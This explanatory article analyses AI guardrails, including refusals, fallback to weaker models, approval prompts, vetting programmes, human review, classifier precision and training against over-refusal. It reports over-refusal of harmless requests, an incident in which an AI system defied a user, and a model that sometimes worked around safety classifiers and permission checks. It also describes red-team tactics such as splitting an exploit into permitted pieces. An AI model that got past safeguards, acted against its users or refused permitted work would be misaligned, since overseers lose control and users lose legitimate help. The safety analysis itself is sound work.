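Suppose a textbook illustrator asks for an oil painting of the signing of the US Constitution, with the right room and historically accurate people. The evaluators give the event and the people a weight of 3 each, and the room and the style a weight of 1 each. When the prompt is rewritten, only the people are wrong, so the departure is 3/8, or 0.375. With the original prompt, only the room is wrong, so the departure is 1/8, or 0.125. The rewrite therefore accounts for 0.25, and the remaining 0.125 is the model's own error. Pictures vary from run to run, so the evaluators should average the results of many runs with each prompt.

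If evaluators can't switch off the rewriting, they can compare the original prompt with the revised one and mark which requirements survived. Either way, they must judge results against the user's own words, because a grader who saw only the revised prompt could give a perfect score to a picture the user didn't ask for. Automatic measures of text similarity are also risky, since one added phrase can change everyone in the picture while leaving most of the prompt intact.

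The same score works for partial answers, but evaluators should also record which missing items the policy was meant to withhold, so they can tell losses caused by the policy from those caused by a poor answer.

### One request handled three ways

OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives an example of a request that could come from a fireworks technician or a bomb-maker. The user wants to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from 25 metres away and asks for the firing current, battery type, wire length, circuit resistance and chance of a misfire.

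Yuan and colleagues found that o3 refused a blunt version of this request in one sentence but answered a more technical version in full. An honest technician who wrote plainly would therefore have got no help, and known it immediately, while a bomb-maker who wrote like an engineer would have got all the details. OpenAI could detect the inconsistency by testing the two wordings side by side, as the researchers did.

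When given the technical version, GPT-5 said it wouldn't provide the specifications. It pointed the user to safety standards, a licensed professional and the manufacturer's data sheets, and offered a checklist for suppliers and a circuit template without numbers. The answer contained none of the five items, so the departure is 1. It could still score 3 out of 4 on OpenAI's helpfulness scale, because that level includes concrete alternatives that advance the user's goal. A technician who had the data sheets could finish the job using the template, but otherwise would be little better off than after a refusal. The bomb-maker would get much less than o3 had given, though the data sheets might help him too. Both users would know that GPT-5 had withheld the specifications.

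Another service might rewrite the request as a general question about how professionals fire displays safely. The departure is again 1, and the bomb-maker gets an overview with no figures. If the technician sees the new question first, he can reject it and look for a data sheet. If the service discloses the change afterwards, he loses the few minutes it takes to read the overview. If it hides the change, he may assume that the model misunderstood, ask again in different words and get another overview.

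## Passing a request to a weaker model, a vetting programme or a person

Escalation passes a doubtful request on for another decision, whereas refusals, partial answers and rewritten prompts settle it immediately. Escalation can spare an honest user much of the burden of a refusal, but every form of it adds a delay or a chore.

| Passed to | Delay | Burden on the user | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
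| A weaker model | Seconds | Checking a less reliable answer | The weaker model spoils a long job |
| The user | Seconds, or hours if nobody is there | Answering questions | People approve without reading, and attackers lie |
| A vetting programme | Days or weeks, once | Proving identity and accepting monitoring | Honest users don't qualify |
| A human reviewer | Minutes to days | Waiting while a stranger reads the request | The queue outgrows the staff |

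### How fallback works

When a request in one of Anthropic's apps triggers a Fable 5 classifier, the app reruns the request on an Opus model in the same conversation. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, biology and chemistry requests go to Opus 5, and requests for offensive security techniques go to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it.

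Users can turn off automatic switching to a weaker model. A block then pauses the conversation, and the user can reword the message or send it to a weaker model manually. Opus has its own classifiers, which may block the message too.

Some users also pay for blocked requests. Anthropic charges for a biology request that Fable stops before producing any output, then charges separately for the Opus answer. It doesn't charge for a security request stopped at the same point. Anthropic says that billing helps disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that it bills the categories where false positives are rarest. That might not reassure a virologist, because Anthropic counts a block on professional virology as correct rather than as a false positive.

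Developers who call the model through the API get a refusal unless they have enabled fallback. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a setting that retries the request on a model Anthropic recommends, and developers can also choose up to three fallback models themselves. Some refusals have no recommended fallback, such as when a request asks the model to write out its private reasoning. Amazon offers Fable 5.1 through its cloud service, and its documentation warns developers that refusals are materially more common than on earlier Claude models and that their software should treat refusals as a primary kind of response.

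Fallback also fails when the weaker model is overloaded or the customer has reached its usage limit, and the API then returns the original refusal. Users can therefore get more refusals from the same classifier at busy times, which an evaluator who tests only at quiet times will miss.

### Switching models in the middle of a job

Suppose Fable 5.1 has spent three hours tracing a fault in a payment system when a classifier reacts to a line in a log and the request passes to Opus. If the developer's software was receiving the answer piece by piece, Opus gets the text that Fable had written so far in that turn, but not its reasoning or its calls to other software. If the software was waiting for a complete answer, the service discards the partial answer and Opus starts the turn again.

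Opus also can't read the private reasoning from earlier turns, so the API removes it, and Opus can often see what Fable did but not why. If Fable had privately ruled out a repair because it would corrupt the backups, Opus might try that repair. An agent that writes its decisions in ordinary text as it works should lose less information when the model changes, because the new model can still read that text.

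After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This saves customers from paying for attempts that would probably fail again, but it also sends many harmless steps to the weaker model. A switch does the most damage on long and complex tasks, where Anthropic said at launch that Fable 5's lead over its other models was largest.

Switching models also has a smaller, financial cost. A stored copy of the conversation makes later turns cheaper, but each model needs its own copy, so the new model has to build one from scratch. Anthropic's *Fallback credit* explains how a credit offsets the extra charge.

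### Clarifying questions

A model can also ask the user to clear up the doubt. When the software maintainer asks for a program that demonstrates a crash, the model might ask whether an explanation and a test that triggers the crash would be enough. This adds one message to the conversation, but if the maintainer says yes, the model can help without deciding whether they should have a working exploit.

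Questions about intent are less useful because attackers can lie. In the earlier example, 970 of every 1,000 people who request an exploit are defenders. Suppose all the defenders and 80% of the attackers say yes when asked whether they own the code. Defenders then make up 970 of the 994 people who say yes, or 97.6%. The question raises the share of defenders by only 0.6 percentage points, and every honest user has to answer it.

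A model should use clarifying questions to find a safer version of the task that would still serve the user. It should ask them before a long job starts, since an agent that asks at two in the morning may get no reply until nine.

### Approval prompts for agents

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask for the user's approval by default before running a command or changing a file. These prompts mainly protect users from the agent's mistakes, such as deleting the wrong files. They do little to prevent misuse, because a malicious user will approve the harmful actions.

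Approval prompts also depend on people reading them. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97% by August 2026. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are safe and a careful reader would approve them too.

An experiment gives better evidence. Anthropic hired a research vendor to run coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

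The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer who could lose a real database. But that doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the stakes were equally low throughout.

Auto mode replaces most prompts with a classifier, which blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands. Like many misuse classifiers, it checks in two stages. The fast check wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, and the slower one reduces the share wrongly blocked to 0.4%. Anthropic measured both rates on 10,000 real actions by its own employees, whose work may differ from other customers' work.

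When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code hands the decisions back to the user. If the agent is running in an automated process with no user to ask, the process ends.

For harmless work, having a classifier check the agent's actions usually takes much less of the user's time than asking the user to approve them. Suppose a job includes 250 harmless actions that would each need approval, and reading a prompt takes five seconds. The user would spend about 21 minutes approving them. A classifier with a 0.4% error rate would wrongly stop one of them on average, and the agent would often find another way to do the task without help.

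The classifier still misses actions that a careful person might catch. In Anthropic's earlier test, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

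Too many prompts can also lead people to turn off the protection. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Users engage more when the agent presents a whole plan, and they reject 39% of plans. Many of those rejections are probably about the plan's quality rather than its safety, but they show that people read some requests for approval. Users are likely to pay more attention to one decision about a plan than to 50 decisions about commands.

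### Vetting security professionals

Trusted access checks the person instead of the request. Anthropic's main scheme for security work has three tiers, which the company's *Cyber Verification Program* describes as follows.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
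| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, exploit development | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised high-risk testing of critical infrastructure | Organisations, for up to 25 users | None set |

Applicants describe their work and prove their identity. An individual needs a passport or another government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic doesn't accept photocopies or digital IDs, and says a contractor, Persona, holds the images. An organisation must also supply its registration details and confirm that it uses multi-factor authentication and replaces its API keys (passwords for software) at least every seven days. From 15 December 2026, Defense Access will require a stronger form of authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

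Red Team Access also requires background checks on staff, company-controlled devices and evidence of past work. Anthropic reviews applications for Specialized Access together with the US government. An organisation that applies for a higher tier but already qualifies for a lower one gets the lower tier while it waits. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

Anthropic warns that its classifiers may still block permitted work by approved users. The programme changes only the security safeguards, so a biologist who joins will still face the biology ones. By default, members must also let Anthropic retain their data so it can look for misuse.

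OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber is a similar programme. When it opened in February 2026, individuals could verify their identity through ChatGPT, and companies could request access for a team through their OpenAI representative. In *Anthropic Trusted Access For Claude Mythos 5.1 & Fable 5.1*, the blogger George Liu reports enrolling in OpenAI's programme before applying to Anthropic's.

### Vetting biologists

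Biologists gained access later. In August 2026, Anthropic was expanding its free plans for scientists but still limited researchers in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models. It enrolled the first participants in its Life Sciences Verification Program in partnership with the US government. By November, researchers could apply through the programme for Mythos 5.2 with more permissive safeguards for biology. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes access as limited to vetted organisations, with data retained for 30 days by default.

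OpenAI also limits its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* to "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company, and it considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. A biologist outside these institutions cannot join the programme, however good their reasons.

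### Who is left out

Independent penetration testers are the clearest case in security, because they can get Defense Access from Anthropic but not Red Team Access, which covers exploit development and is open only to organisations. The maintainer who wants to demonstrate a crash could need either kind of access, depending on whether Anthropic treats writing the demonstration program as checking a vulnerability or developing an exploit.

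Small firms can qualify for Red Team Access, but new ones may struggle. A testing firm needs an industry accreditation, a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued vulnerability, or similar proof. Without any of these, it must have been registered for at least a year, have at least two certified testers, and provide a recent report, contract or client reference.

Firms that work for clients need a further approval for each service, which takes about a week. They can't yet get approval for a product that lets customers prompt the model directly. These rules mainly burden consultancies, which smaller companies often rely on because they have no security team.

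Access can also depend on an applicant's location. In September 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations while it discussed wider access with the US government. According to an October version of its *Cyber Verification Program* page, Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the applicant to share access, and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. These concerns about diversion are reasonable, but an honest defender in a country that raises them can't do anything to resolve them.

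The exclusions can also affect competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. If access makes one firm much faster, rivals still waiting for a decision may lose clients to it.

Some people who could qualify for a vetting programme decide not to apply. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer in Estonia describes asking Claude Code to look for security problems in a product he works on. It found one with a one-line fix, but a safeguard stopped the repair. He objected to the wait, the ID check and the loss of any exemption from data retention, and used GLM 5.3, a model with downloadable weights, to confirm and fix the problem instead.

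This is one angry account, but it illustrates how vetting can hide a classifier's mistake. Anthropic says that reviewing code and patching known issues don't require verification, so the classifier probably blocked the repair in error. Sending him to the programme meant asking him to show his passport to get around that error. He also wanted to test whether public exploits worked against his own services, and vetting would have been the intended route for that.

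### Lowering the privacy cost

Data retention rules keep out some organisations that pass every other check. When Fable 5 launched, its 30-day retention rule overrode some companies' zero-retention agreements, as Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) pointed out. A bank or law firm may have promised its own clients that no outside company will store their information.

Anthropic keeps data because an attacker can spread one operation across many sessions and accounts, each of which looks harmless. Checking each request separately and then deleting it would miss the pattern. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* presents a compromise designed with more than 100 customers. The customer stores the records in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys, and Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of them. Any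 warning goes to the customer's staff, so nobody at Anthropic has to read the data.

Anthropic doesn't charge for this, although the customer pays its cloud provider for storage. The larger cost is labour. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* notes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue. Unlike a clinic with one part-time IT technician, a large bank already employs people for this.

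The design also depends on trusting the customer. If a company's own managers were misusing the model, the warnings would go to that same company. It makes sense for Anthropic to check eligibility first, and the *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* sign-up page states that applying doesn't guarantee access. But the check again favours established organisations.

The system was still unavailable in late November 2026. Until it is available, Anthropic lets eligible customers use its Fable models with zero retention. During that time, eligible members of the cyber programme who already have zero retention can also keep it for Mythos 5.2. The Stack reports that OpenAI introduced a similar policy a month before Anthropic announced its own.

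### Human review

A person can notice context that a classifier misses, such as a course syllabus attached to an alarming question. But a large service produces far too many flags for people to read. At two minutes each, 50,000 flags a day take about 1,670 hours to review. If a reviewer can do six hours of careful reading in a shift, the company needs about 278 reviewers on duty every day.

Suppose it has 20, who can read 3,600 flags. Another model has to choose which ones they see. As in the earlier example, about 950 of the flagged requests are harmful. If the model ranks the flags by risk and puts 80% of the harmful ones in the reviewers' queue, the day looks like this:

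| | Harmful | Legitimate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reads the request | 760 | 2,840 | 3,600 |
| Nobody reads the request | 190 | 46,210 | 46,400 |

If the service keeps the unread requests blocked, even perfect reviewers can approve only 2,840 of the 49,050 legitimate requests, or 6%. If it releases them, 46,210 legitimate requests go through immediately, along with 190 harmful ones. Either way, the outcome for most users depends on the model that filters the queue and on what the service does by default with the requests that model leaves out. A company that advertises human review should therefore publish the share of flagged requests that people read.

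Reviewers also make mistakes. If they are wrong 10% of the time, they will keep 284 legitimate requests blocked and release 76 harmful ones. Two minutes may be enough to recognise a chemistry lesson, but not to judge a protein design. More time wouldn't help if a security team and a thief would word the request the same way. Reviewers may also tire of approving similar cases, as the Claude Code testers seem to have done.

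The wait can become long even when the company is only slightly short of staff. If 4,000 flags a day reach reviewers who can handle 3,600, the backlog grows by 400 a day. After nine days, a new request waits a full day before anyone opens it.

Human review also reduces privacy, because a stranger may read a patient's history or an unpublished patent. Some customers can't allow that. Anthropic found that companies in regulated industries often needed the reviewer to be one of their own employees, since strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents. Logging each time a person opens a record helps detect snooping, but it doesn't prevent the reviewer from seeing the record.

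Because reviewers can handle so few requests, they may help more users by correcting the classifier than by deciding individual cases. If they find that it keeps blocking questions about a common blood test, changing its rules could let thousands of later patients get an answer, though the person who reported the problem may still have to find one elsewhere.

### When escalation costs less than refusal

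For a single question, fallback nearly always inconveniences an honest user less than refusal, if a label shows which model answered and the user can judge the result. On a long job, fallback can waste more time than stopping. If the user would take an hour to notice that the job had stopped and four hours to repair a botched continuation, fallback saves time on average only if the weaker model botches fewer than one job in four. For work that is hard to repair, such as changes to a live database, the service should pause instead.

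A clarifying question is better for users than an immediate refusal if it leads to a useful answer often enough. If a wrongful refusal loses a user six minutes and answering a question takes 20 seconds, asking saves time overall when it leads to a useful answer more than once in 18 times. An approval prompt is better than blocking an agent's action if someone is there to answer, they see few enough prompts to read them, and the prompt concerns a risk the user would want to avoid.

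Vetting is worthwhile only for people whom guardrails often block. If an application takes three hours and each refusal wastes six minutes, access has to prevent 30 refusals to make up for the time spent applying. An analyst who is blocked five times a day would recover that time in six working days, while someone blocked once a month would need two and a half years. Both also have to accept the privacy terms. Security teams should apply before they need access, because even a two-day wait is too long during an attack.

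Human review harms legitimate users less than a final refusal when the answer will still be useful after the wait and the reviewer has a realistic chance of recognising that the request is legitimate. A researcher with a grant proposal due next month can work on another part while waiting two days for a decision. When an attacker is encrypting a hospital's records, the hospital needs an answer within minutes, even from a weaker model.

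## Making a guardrail more precise

Escalation helps legitimate users after a guardrail has stopped them. A more precise guardrail would stop fewer of them and still catch as many harmful requests. To achieve this, the company has to make the classifier, or the model itself, better at telling harmful requests from legitimate ones. Raising the threshold for blocking also stops fewer legitimate users, but it lets more harmful requests through.

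To make a classifier more precise, a team usually collects legitimate requests that the classifier wrongly stopped, rewrites the rules, generates new examples, retrains the classifier, tests it for both wrongful stops and missed harmful requests, and then releases it gradually. Anthropic changed its Fable classifiers three times between June and September 2026, and has described enough of the work for readers to follow most of these steps.

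### Collecting and labelling wrongful stops

The team starts with a random sample of blocked requests, and experts label each one against the company's written rules. Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign, and a classifier can easily miss some of the distinctions. Debugging is benign unless the program is malware, in which case it is prohibited, but taking malware apart to see how it works is benign. A classifier that reacted mainly to the name of a virus would wrongly flag that analysis.

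The label should include the reason for the stop, since retraining can correct a misclassification but not a rule the company chose deliberately. Anthropic's use of "false positive" varies on whether deliberate blocks count. In its August post on biology, Anthropic applies the term to harmless requests inside the safety margin, which it blocks on purpose. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". On a strict reading of the second definition, a wider margin adds no false positives.

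Next, the team looks for patterns in the wrongful stops. If a quarter of them come from people pasting in blood-test results, one new rule may fix all of those. The team also needs the harmful requests that most resemble the wrongly stopped ones, to check that the new rule doesn't let them through.

### Rewriting the rules and generating examples

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes how the company trains a classifier from a set of written rules, which it calls a constitution. The constitution lists what to allow as well as what to block, and would allow a recipe for mustard but not one for mustard gas. A language model uses the list to write many examples of both kinds of content. The team then translates some of the examples, disguises others with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a guardrail), and trains the classifier on the results. After changing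 a rule, the company can generate new examples instead of waiting for users to supply them.

The August 2026 revision of Fable 5's biology classifier followed this method. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, produced new training data from the revised rules and retrained the classifier. This cut biology-related fallbacks by 85%.

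The most useful examples come in pairs that differ only in the detail that matters. Under Fable 5.1's rules, anyone may use the model to search source code for vulnerabilities, but the classifier should block the same search in a compiled program, the machine-readable form in which companies usually distribute software. Anthropic reasons that defenders generally have the source code and attackers often don't. To make such a pair, a team could attach source code to one copy of a request and a compiled program to another. The classifier would have to learn the difference between the files, because the wording is identical.

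To train its security classifiers, Anthropic also collected exchanges that broke the rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and repeatedly added new attacks from automated attackers. It gave extra weight to long agent tasks, which make large-scale abuse possible. These examples help detection, but without harmless counterparts they could train the classifiers to flag any long technical session.

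The security classifier that Anthropic added in June, after Amazon's report, shows the risk of focusing on one attack. It blocked over 99% of attempts to use the reported technique, but Anthropic didn't say how much additional harmless coding it flagged. The best outside estimate of the damage to legitimate coding is the drop in Mercor's software engineering score.

### Putting a cheap check before a strong one

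A team can also reduce wrongful stops by changing how classifiers work together. In an automated test, the 2025 system's separate request and answer classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%, but they increased the compute needed to run the model by 23.7%.

In 2026, Cunningham and colleagues tested a two-stage design that sends only suspicious traffic, about a tenth of the total in one version, to a stronger classifier. That classifier can be larger and more accurate because it processes less traffic.

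On the hypothetical service with 10 million requests a day, a strong classifier that wrongly stopped 0.5% of all requests would stop about 50,000 legitimate ones. If it ran only on the tenth of traffic flagged by a lightweight first check, and made errors at the same rate, it would stop about 5,000. The real reduction would be smaller, since that tenth contains the hardest cases. Using two stages can also lower detection, because the strong classifier never runs on the harmful requests that the first check misses. If the first check catches 99% of harmful requests and the strong classifier catches 96% of those, the system catches about 95%.

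The team saved more computing power with probes, which are very small classifiers that read the model's internal activity. The model produces this activity anyway, so reading it takes almost no extra computing power. The final system needed about one-fortieth as much computing power as a single strong classifier that read every exchange, and it refused 0.05% of live traffic, down from 0.38%. Attackers found one serious vulnerability in 198,000 attempts, about a quarter of the rate for the 2025 system. These results are good evidence of greater precision because they cover both kinds of error, although one vulnerability is too few to estimate the new rate closely.

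Fable 5.1's security safeguards also pair a probe with a separate language model. The safeguards combine both results to determine whether to block, so a borderline result from one can count for less if the other has high confidence.

### Testing for both kinds of error

Anthropic's June and August figures are hard to compare. It published a detection rate but no false positive rate for the June classifier, and the fall in fallbacks but no detection rate for the August one. On the August classifier's detection, it said only that it had checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. The 85% fall in fallbacks could have come from better rules or from a looser threshold. Anthropic's account of the rewriting makes better rules the more likely explanation, but only a detection rate could confirm it.

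Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's security classifier for both kinds of error. It blocked less defensive work than Fable 5's classifier and caught essentially everything in a set of harmful security requests, a result Anthropic calls full saturation. But Fable 5's safeguards had already blocked 100% of offensive tasks in tests without attempts at evasion, according to SC Media. A test on which both versions score close to 100% can't reveal a small loss of detection.

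Tests with a determined attacker can show larger differences between models. In one, an automated attacker gets 400 calls to the model and can go back and try again whenever a classifier blocks it. SC Media reports that, at launch, the attacker succeeded in 5.4% of attempts against Fable 5 and 56.6% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic later changed some of the tasks, reran the test, and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5. The 5.4% figure comes from the older tasks, so it isn't a baseline for Fable 5.1.

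Outside testers also attacked Fable 5.1. Gray Swan's automated attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful answers to two of the dual-use ones. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours trying to reproduce known exploits and never got a complete one from Fable 5.1 alone. In ten sessions, however, its testers divided the work into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a repair and a test to verify it. In four of those sessions, they then got a working exploit with help from a weaker model.

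Anthropic doesn't count the permitted pieces as misses, which is consistent with its policy. But relaxing the policy can then increase harm without lowering the detection rate. Once source-code searches are permitted, an attacker's search no longer counts as a false negative, however much damage follows. A team that relaxes a rule should therefore also measure detection under the old rule, at least for the requests it believes are most dangerous.

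The clearest matched figures in the Fable 5.1 system card measure the model's trained refusals without the classifiers. Anthropic sent the model harmful and harmless requests on 16 subjects in seven languages, both through the API with no system prompt and through its Claude.ai app.

| | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| API: harmless requests refused | 0.01% | 0% |
| API: harmful requests assisted | 3.06% | 5.33% |
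| Claude.ai: harmless requests refused | 0.59% | 0.34% |
| Claude.ai: harmful requests assisted | 0.46% | 0.47% |

The newer model was more precise on Claude.ai, where refusals of harmless requests fell by about two-fifths and assistance with harmful ones barely changed. On the API, there was already almost no over-refusal, and assistance with harmful requests rose. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 on the API came from questions about illegal drugs. In one case, the model declined to name a dose but explained how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's strict grading counted this response as a failure, though a health worker might disagree.

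### Releasing the new version in stages

After testing, a team can run the new classifier in shadow mode, then apply it to a small random share of accounts and widen the release if nothing goes wrong. A small release is much better at revealing wrongful stops than misses. If the imagined service gave the new classifier 1% of its traffic for a week, the classifier would handle 700,000 requests. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, it would wrongly stop about 3,500 of them, enough to measure an improvement. Only about 70 of the requests would be harmful, and the company wouldn't know which ones the classifier had missed, so evidence about misses has to come from attack tests before release.

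A company can also try a relaxed rule on a less capable model first. Anthropic let all users search source code for vulnerabilities with Opus 5 before it did so with Fable 5.1. Opus 5 is much worse than Mythos 5 at turning vulnerabilities into exploits, so a mistake in the rule would probably have done less harm with Opus 5.

A company that waits too long to narrow a broad classifier may also lose the customers it blocks. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, says his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of its interventions.

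### What "60% fewer interventions" can mean

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September, it told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer security interventions per session on average, according to a passage quoted by the software vendor Waxell. Waxell also describes the change as 60% fewer false positives, but interventions include correct blocks as well as mistaken ones, and their number can fall because the company has changed its mind about what to block.

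Suppose the old classifier made 1,000 interventions, including 400 on source-code searches that the new policy permits. The two new classifiers below each make 400 interventions.

| Requests stopped | Old classifier | New, more precise | New, looser threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source-code searches | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Other legitimate requests | 550 | 350 | 370 |
| Harmful requests | 50 | 50 | 30 |
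| Total | 1,000 | 400 | 400 |

Both classifiers reduce interventions by 60%. For the more precise one, two-thirds of that reduction comes from the new policy. Among the other legitimate requests, it cuts wrongful stops by 36%. It also catches every harmful request that the old classifier caught, while the looser one misses 20 of them.

To separate these effects, a team can take a fixed sample of old requests, label each one under both the old and the new rules, and run both classifiers on the sample. Differences between the two classifiers' results under the old rules can't come from the policy change. The sample should include enough harmful requests to show whether detection fell, which may mean adding some from attack tests.

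Anthropic's results offer a partial check of this kind. Secure coding, repairing known flaws and responding to incidents were already in its benign category before Fable 5.1, so permitting source-code searches doesn't by itself explain why the classifier blocked less of this work. The attack tests found no obvious loss of robustness, which makes a looser threshold a less likely explanation. Greater precision is therefore probably part of the explanation, but its share of the 60% is unknown. The policy change may also have helped indirectly, because a classifier that must block searches for flaws can easily block repairs by mistake, and that mistake is easier to avoid once the searches are allowed.

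Axios's September article also mentions 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions. That figure probably describes the August revision, not a second improvement, because it matches that revision and the system card says Fable 5.1 has the same biology safeguards as Fable 5.

With Fable 5.2 in November, Anthropic kept strong safeguards in both fields and pointed professionals to its recently expanded verification programmes. Vetting more people means the classifiers stop fewer legitimate users, but it doesn't make the classifiers more precise. Comparing Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1 would require both error rates for the same group of users.

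### Separating harmless prompts from harmful ones in training

Better classifiers can't fix refusals that come from the model itself. Developers usually teach a model to refuse by showing it harmful requests paired with refusals, and the habit spreads to harmless requests that look similar. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, traced how this happens. When a model trains on a refusal to one prompt, *x*, its chance of refusing another prompt, *x*′, changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

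Δ*P*(refusal to *x*′) ∝ *K*(*x*′, *x*).

Here *K* measures how much a training step on *x* changes the model's answer to *x*′. It was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them, and it stayed high throughout ordinary safety training. For example, one harmless prompt asked about eliminating jobs at a company, and a harmful one asked about "terminating" disliked people. The probability of refusing even an ordinary prompt about hurricanes rose to about 10% for part of the training.

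The researchers therefore added a stage called contrastive refinement before safety training. They gave the model 250 harmless but suspicious-looking prompts and 500 harmful ones, and adjusted its middle layers so that its internal representations of the two groups moved apart. The adjustment was strongest for pairs of prompts with the most similar representations. The later layers stayed fixed during this stage. Safety training then proceeded as usual, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals.

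The table compares models that had only the usual safety training with models that also had the extra stage. The last column gives the share of comparisons on ordinary instructions in which a language model preferred the refined model's answer, so 50% is a tie.

| Model | Hard OR-Bench prompts answered | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Refined model's answers preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 72% → 83% | 72% → 81% | 51.8% |
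| Qwen2.5-7B | 34% → 71% | 95% → 94% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 59% → 85% | 93% → 91% | 46.0% |

These are large gains on harmless prompts for a small loss of safety in the two bigger models. Extra harmless examples alone don't fully explain the improvement. When the researchers instead added the 250 harmless prompts to Qwen2.5-7B's ordinary safety training, it answered 53% of the OR-Bench prompts, well short of 71%. The 250 prompts came from XSTest, so the refined models' very high scores on that test aren't evidence that the method generalises.

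The method also slightly reduced answer quality in both larger models, and Llama's score on one science test fell from 45% to 39%. The team counted refusals by matching stock phrases, so some of the additional "answers" may be evasions.

### Removing the stock refusal

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the training answers instead. A typical training refusal opens with a stock sentence, such as an apology for being unable to help, and then gives a reason. The researchers removed the stock sentence from 256 such refusals. In another version, they also named the requested act in the reason, for example by writing that counterfeiting money is illegal rather than that "this kind of behavior" is. They also trained every model on the same 1,024 ordinary examples.

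| Model and training answers | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Requests in a harmful set answered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, stock sentence and reason | 39% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason only | 71% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, reason naming the act | 80% | 5% |
| Mistral 7B, stock sentence and reason | 49% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B, reason only | 75% | 6% |
| Mistral 7B, reason naming the act | 83% | 8% |

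The change let through far more harmless requests than harmful ones, but detection of harmful requests got slightly worse. On four tests with disguised or adversarial requests, the reason-only models did about as well as those trained on full refusals. The reason-only Llama complied with 20% of those requests, compared with 21% for the Llama trained on full refusals. For Mistral, the figures were 15% and 16%.

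Further experiments suggest that the stock sentence matters because any fixed opening makes it easier for the model to rely on alarming words instead of the whole request. When Kim and Kim used the sentence only in training answers to requests containing "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions with that word, down from 88%, and its answers to questions about drugs, killing and stealing hardly changed. The model seems to have learned to connect the sentence with the word. Putting "Thank you for asking!", which isn't a refusal, before every reason also lowered the share of XSTest questions that Llama answered, from 71% to 44%.

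The remedy takes little effort, since a developer can edit the training data without changing the training method. It also worked without training when the researchers put a few edited examples in the prompt. But both papers mainly tested small open models with brief safety training, so the gains may be smaller in a commercial model. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's API test, which leaves these methods little to improve there. They are more promising for developers whose adapted open models refuse too much.

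### A possible side effect of refusal training

Strong refusal training might also make a model behave badly in ways other than refusing. In *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* (2026), simeon_c argues that training a model to resist every attempt at persuasion makes it "paranoid" about anything close to a forbidden subject. According to simeon_c, these models resist manipulation better than any human does, so it would be unsurprising if that resistance distorted their behaviour on related subjects. An agent might then work against an honest user whose task merely touches on cybersecurity.

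This is a hypothesis based on one incident, in which an AI system defied the author's co-founder. Lu and colleagues found that refusals spread to similar prompts, which makes part of it plausible. But they measured refusals, which are very different from acting against the user.

Trouble in security work also has simpler explanations. Developers test models heavily in this area, so they find more incidents there, and the tasks involve getting around barriers. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and concluded that the model was trying to finish the user's task.

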